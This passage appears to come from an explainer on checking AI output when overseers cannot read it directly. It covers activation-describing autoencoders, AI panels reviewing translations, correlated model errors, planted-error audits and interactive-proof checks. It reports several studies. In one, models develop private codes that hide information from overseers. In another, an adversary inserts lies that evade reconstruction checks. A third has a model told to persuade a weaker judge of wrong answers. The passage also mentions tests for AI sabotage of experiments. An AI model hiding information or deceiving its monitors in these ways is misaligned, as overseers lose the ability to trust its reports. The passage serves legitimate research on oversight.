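| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second pair did almost as well with descriptions that were more than 99% implausible. In the normal pair, the rewarded training made the descriptions less plausible.

Even when Claude was making things up, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, so the second pair was not purely a reshuffling. That part of a description matters most for the reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner trained a pair on only the final paragraph of each summary, which covers the last word, it still recovered 67%. The score may therefore depend mostly on a few true words, while the false ones contribute little. The false claims may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor can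 use.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained the system on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four pairs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. For example, one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

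Yet the same descriptions were useful. Another model that saw only the description could pick the real continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A reader can still learn from a description that the text is about somebody's real name, even if every name in the description is wrong. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur, and check their conclusions by other methods.

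Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify an activation. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing what it is about.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar gap in an experiment on one released pair. The reconstructor matched descriptions to the right activation rather than to other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original was the better match only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance. The test treats the verbalizer's own description as true, which the other studies give reason to doubt. It also gave the reconstructor the real activation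 for comparison, which no human overseer could use.

### Changing the reader

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, comes closest to observing a private code in use. Dingeto used small models and stories built from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed codes in which false wording carried information that the reconstructor relied on. One code used a detail that the story had not reached yet. Anything the verbalizer wrote about that detail was a guess, so the wording could be used to signal something else.

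Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on the verbalizer's output. The share of coded statements that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the true statements kept their effect. If the new reconstructor were just worse, the true statements should have lost some of their effect too. This is good evidence for using a return step that was not trained with the forward step.

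Dingeto did not find such codes in a released pair for Qwen2.5-7B. The problem there was that most details made no difference to the reconstruction. Changing a specific claim to a false one affected it in only about 2% of cases. That is a lower bound, since the test detected only 28% of topics known to be in the activation. If it missed details at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7%, and the verbalizer would still not be penalized for inventing most details.

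One way around this is to train the model under study so that a simple program, called a *probe*, can read chosen facts from its activations. Dingeto tried this on a small language model, then had an adversary rewrite descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. The rewriting removed about 87% of the penalty that a lie would normally incur. The probe still ranked a true claim above a false one 95% of the time, compared with 51% on a model without this training. However, the developer has to choose in advance which facts the probe can read.

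Another approach is to reward true claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the first 100 training steps improved the descriptions on all their tests. After that, the reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for some purposes, such as telling when a book was written. They then added a final phase of 50 steps in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions considerably more accurate without worsening most other results. When they had used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer had learned to be vague.

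## Can other AI models take the place of bilingual reviewers?

Survey teams have several people read the translation itself, so they catch errors that back-translation hides. When nobody available can read it, an overseer can ask several AI models to read it instead. How well this works depends largely on whether the models make different mistakes, and in most tests they make many of the same ones.

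### Filling the roles in a team

A clinic that needs a leaflet in a language nobody on its staff reads could use TRAPD, the survey teams' procedure, with models in most of the roles.

| Role | Closest substitute | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translators | Models from different companies, each working without the others' drafts | Drafts that go wrong in different places |
| Reviewers | Models that read every draft beside the source text and list objections | Reviewers who don't share the translators' mistakes |
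| Topic expert | The overseer, who knows what the source text is supposed to mean | Little, if the models ask the right questions |
| Adjudicator | Another model, or the overseer after reading the arguments in English | A responsible person who can read the target text |
| Pretest respondents | Models that answer as patients might | Real patients |
| Note-takers | The models, which record each objection and the reply | Someone who can check the notes against the target text |

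The adjudicator has no clear substitute. An overseer who adjudicates has to choose between two accounts of a sentence they can't read, but if a model does it instead, nobody responsible for the leaflet has read it.

Pretesting is just as hard to replace. A model might guess that some patients would find a word difficult. A professional translator made that guess about *Individuum*, but Walde and Völlm still had to ask the patients.

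A clinic that can't find a bilingual reviewer can sometimes test a translated leaflet by giving it to a patient who speaks only the target language and watching whether they measure out the right dose. For a formal theorem, or a text that only other AI systems will read, there may be no ordinary users to watch.

### Models often make the same mistakes

If reviewers make different mistakes, the others can outvote the one that is wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this holds for nine models from seven companies. In two of the tests, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to comparing a source text with a returned text. In another, they chose the better of two explanations. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct.

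On one set of 1,000 sentence pairs, all nine models were wrong about the same 51. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. Let *k* be the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together:

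**effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* - 1)*r*)**

In the first set, *r* was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar judges could raise this to at most 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

| Test | Majority of nine | Best single model | Expected from nine independent judges | Effective votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94% | 2.2 |
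| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 92% | 2.4 |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96% | 2.5 |

By the same measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Changing the models' instructions had little effect, and cleverer ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

Some of these "errors" are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. But on the pairs that all nine models got wrong, about half of the mistakes involved reporting a contradiction where most people saw none. A panel of models with that tendency would raise the same false alarms about a returned text.

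A panel of models is still useful, because an overseer without the correct answers can't tell which model is best. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and instructions were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any single combination. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. A clinic that can afford three AI reviewers should therefore use models from three companies rather than one model with three sets of instructions.

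Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of such cases, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

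Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better reviewers will make fewer mistakes, but a growing share of those mistakes may be ones the translator also makes. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker accepted the wrong answers that it shared and marked down models more accurate than itself.

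AI models also tend to make the same mistakes in other subjects. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%.

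Yet at least one of those 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so an objection raised by only one model can deserve more weight than a single vote. Instead of dismissing such objections, the clinic could copy the European Social Survey's rule that a translation team must respond to every objection. Somebody would then have to judge the responses, which brings back the problem of the adjudicator.

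### What disagreement between models can reveal

Disagreement between models might show where to look for errors, even if agreement proves little. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question, then measured how improbable each word of the answer was under a second model. For example, Llama 3 8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5 7B gave "1942" a low probability, which was a good reason to check the date.

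A warning sign's score is how often a wrong answer looked more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On a broad multiple-choice test, a second model's surprise when reading the answers scored 0.73 on average, and the answering model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. A model can be confidently wrong, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

Results varied a lot between pairs of models. When Qwen2.5 7B checked OLMo 7B on the multiple-choice test, surprise scored 0.90, against 0.50 for OLMo's own uncertainty. When it checked Llama 3 8B on trivia questions that came with a passage to read, surprise scored 0.77, while one measure of Llama's own uncertainty scored 0.89. On the multiple-choice test, the checking model didn't have to be the stronger one to be useful. These models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, so the figures may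 not hold for the models an overseer would use now.

Translation makes disagreement between models harder to interpret, because a sentence can have many good translations. A reviewing model may rate one as improbable just because it would have worded the sentence differently. And if the translating and reviewing models have both learned to translate "depressed" as *depressiv*, neither will rate that word as improbable.

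### Two checks on translations from Pali

In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) tested warning signs of this kind on Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3 each translated 15,493 passages into English. Few people can translate Pali well, so Metzger aimed to decide which translations they should read first.

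Here an English-speaking overseer can read the target text but not the source. GPT-5.5 translated the English back into Pali, and a program measured how much its spelling differed from the original. Another check, which needed no back-translation, combined two signs of risk: unusual wording in the Pali passage and a large difference between the English translation and those of the other two models.

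Metzger compared the checks on 3,000 translations with 207 major errors, such as a reversed meaning or a missing essential phrase. Each check picked out the 600 translations it ranked as riskiest. Back-translation caught 139 of the major errors and the combined check caught 147, with 128 in common. The other numbers in this table follow from those:

| | Combined check caught it | Combined check missed it | Total |
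| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back-translation caught it | 128 | 11 | 139 |
| Back-translation missed it | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Total | 147 | 60 | 207 |

Back-translation missed 68 of the 207 errors (33%), and the combined check missed 60 (29%). If the misses were independent, about 20 errors (33% of 29% of 207) would have been missed by both checks, but both missed 49.

An overseer wouldn't know that there were 207 errors and might try to estimate the total from the overlap. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Back-translation caught 128 of the 147 errors that the combined check caught, or 87%. If it caught 87% of *all* the errors, the total would be:

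**139 × 147 / 128 ≈ 160**

The two checks together caught 158 different errors, so the overseer would conclude that only about two were left, when there were actually 49. The estimate is too low because both checks tend to catch the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones.

Metzger chose the sample to contain many risky translations, which probably increased the overlap. The sample included the 500 highest-risk translations in the collection, which contained 140 of the 207 major errors. The score that selected them also used unusual wording and disagreement between models, which favoured the combined check. Metzger estimates that 2.9% of translations in the whole collection have major errors.

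Models also produced most of the labels. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read the Pali, the English and a published human translation, and an error counted as major only if at least two of them labelled it major. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, then labelled 500 of the translations. The models found 85 of the 91 errors that Metzger considered major, but they also gave that label to 32 other translations. Because GPT-5.5 wrote the back-translations and helped to label the errors, errors it tends to miss could be missing from the 207.

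Direct reading worked much better than either check. The same three models scored each translation by reading the Pali and the English, without the human translation. The 600 translations with the lowest scores contained 94.7% of the major errors. This figure is inflated because these models had also supplied the labels, but their scores were still the best warning sign when Metzger used the 500 human labels instead. Adding the other two checks to the scores made the ranking slightly worse.

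The reviewers' strength mattered. When the reviewers were models about as capable as the translators, the 600 translations they scored worst contained 79.2% of the major errors. This weaker panel also added little to the stronger panel's work. When limited to picking 300 translations, the stronger panel missed 38 major errors, and the weaker panel caught 5 of them. Independent reviewers with the weaker panel's success rate would have caught about 23.

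This is a good reason for an overseer to spend money on a strong model that reads both texts before spending it on back-translation. But as Metzger points out, the strongest available model may already be doing the translating, in which case there is no stronger model to review the translation.

### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

An overseer can measure a review process by slipping in translations that are known to be wrong and counting how many get through. If reviewers miss a share *p* of such errors, the chance that they catch all of *n* planted ones is (1 - *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

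**(1 - *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n***

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If a team catches all 30 planted errors, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of similar errors. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to catch 300 out of 300. Missing two out of 60, instead of none, raises the limit from 5% to about 10%.

An overseer who can't read the target language can still plant errors by changing the source text. For example, they can have a model translate "take two tablets" and show the reviewers that translation beside "take three tablets". This only works if the translation preserves the detail that was changed. The overseer should also mix in unaltered pairs, since a reviewer that rejects everything will catch every planted error.

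The limit applies only to errors like the planted ones. An overseer who doesn't know that *depressiv* suggests an illness won't think to plant that error. Planting sixty wrong numbers also shows little about whether reviewers would catch a wrong tone. If sixty planted errors are split equally among three kinds, and the reviewers catch them all, the limit for each kind is about 14%.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports some experiments that show how misleading an audit can be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended answers to difficult exam questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Sonnet and decided whether to accept the answers. In some runs, the researchers told Sonnet to defend an answer it knew to be wrong. In others, Sonnet gave its own answers, some of which were mistaken.

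| Wrong answers | Accepted by Haiku |
| --- | --- |
| Planted, science questions | 12 of 198 (6%) |
| Planted, with advice on convincing a smaller model | 18 of 198 (9%) |
| Sonnet's own mistakes, same set of questions | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| Sonnet's own mistakes, a harder exam | 134 of 417 (32%) |

An audit with planted answers would have estimated Haiku's miss rate at 6% to 9%. Haiku accepted Sonnet's own mistakes more often, though there were only 47 of them. It did far worse on the harder exam, where it accepted only 25% of Sonnet's *correct* answers, so its approval was no sign that an answer was right.

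Real errors found in earlier translations would make better test cases. The European Social Survey's verifiers have listed such errors, including subtle ones, for many languages. AI companies could do something similar for research. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal to test whether a company's oversight would notice an AI system instructed to sabotage experiments.

### Reading the reviewers' arguments

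An overseer who acts as adjudicator will read the models' comments on the translation before deciding. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge answers with this kind of help. Some of the questions were about Lojban, an invented language that few people know.

In one study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban after talking to GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually right. They answered 71% correctly. They would have scored 75% if they had accepted the answer GPT-3.5 gave when asked directly.

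In the other study, 106 freelancers had more time. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". According to GPT-4's explanation, one option meant "cry" and the other "scream". Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, such as the exact meaning of each verb.

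The list didn't help, since people with it averaged 73% and people without it averaged 74%. Someone who always trusted GPT-4 would again have scored 75%. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any part of an answer made people trust its conclusion. Similarly, someone who looks up nine words of a translation and finds them correct may feel surer about the tenth without checking it.

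Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen AI answers. Ten people are too few to show that people do better alone, but the results suggest that seeing GPT-4's answers pulled people's scores towards GPT-4's own.

In the study with GPT-3.5, half of the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the rest on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly better. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. An overseer could try this method by asking one model to argue that a translation is right and another that it is wrong, before finding out what the reviewers concluded. It would also make sense to read the returned text and write down any doubts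 first.

### Checks with a known chance of failure

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc ask what a person would need in order to trust an argument that they could not have produced. They start from *interactive proofs*, a method in computer science in which a weak checker questions a powerful party that may be lying. Their version allows for a person who sometimes makes mistakes. It has several requirements:

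- The claim stays the same throughout. If the model revises its answer, the review starts again.
- If the claim is false, each check has a known minimum chance of exposing it, whatever the model says.
- The person has a known minimum chance of doing each check correctly, even if the model presents its evidence confusingly.
- If the claim is true, an honest model can usually supply what the check needs.
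- The person decides in advance how much evidence is enough, and has time to collect it.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement (for example, Lee's talk and Lee's panel must not overlap), then picks requirements at random and checks each against the records. If one of 100 requirements fails, a random pick has a 1% chance of finding it.

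Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. A false claim then passes one check with a probability of at most:

**1 - *c*(1 - *q*)**

For the schedule, *q* is 0.99. If the organizer is right 90% of the time, a bad schedule can pass each check with probability 0.991. It takes 332 passed checks in a row to bring the chance of accepting it below 5%. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 comparisons and, if the organizer's mistakes are independent, would miss the conflict about 1% of the time.

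Random checks work better when an error affects many of the possible checks. A standard method for checking the product of two large tables of numbers combines the entries at random, so that a wrong product passes each check at most half the time. In an example with assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks would let through a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time. Redoing the multiplication by hand could let one through 6.2% of the time, because the person has more chances to make a mistake.

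Back-translation doesn't meet these requirements, because nobody knows the highest chance that a wrong translation will pass. For some errors it may be 100%. If *depressiv* always comes back as "depressed", repeating the check a hundred times won't catch the error. A model can serve as the checker only if there is a known upper limit on its chance of passing a false claim, whatever the other model writes. The error rates from Kohli's and Metzger's experiments are averages, so they don't provide this limit, and neither does an audit with planted errors.

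Sampling the actual work can provide such a limit when the overseer can read it. Suppose a model has sorted 1,000 payments by type of expense. The overseer draws 60 at random and checks each against its receipt. If the model misplaced at least 50 payments, the sample would have less than a 5% chance of missing them all, provided the overseer judges each one correctly. The arithmetic is the same as for planted errors, but the overseer doesn't have to guess what the errors look like. A member of the clinic's staff could check every dose and telephone number in the leaflet, but not the sentences around them.
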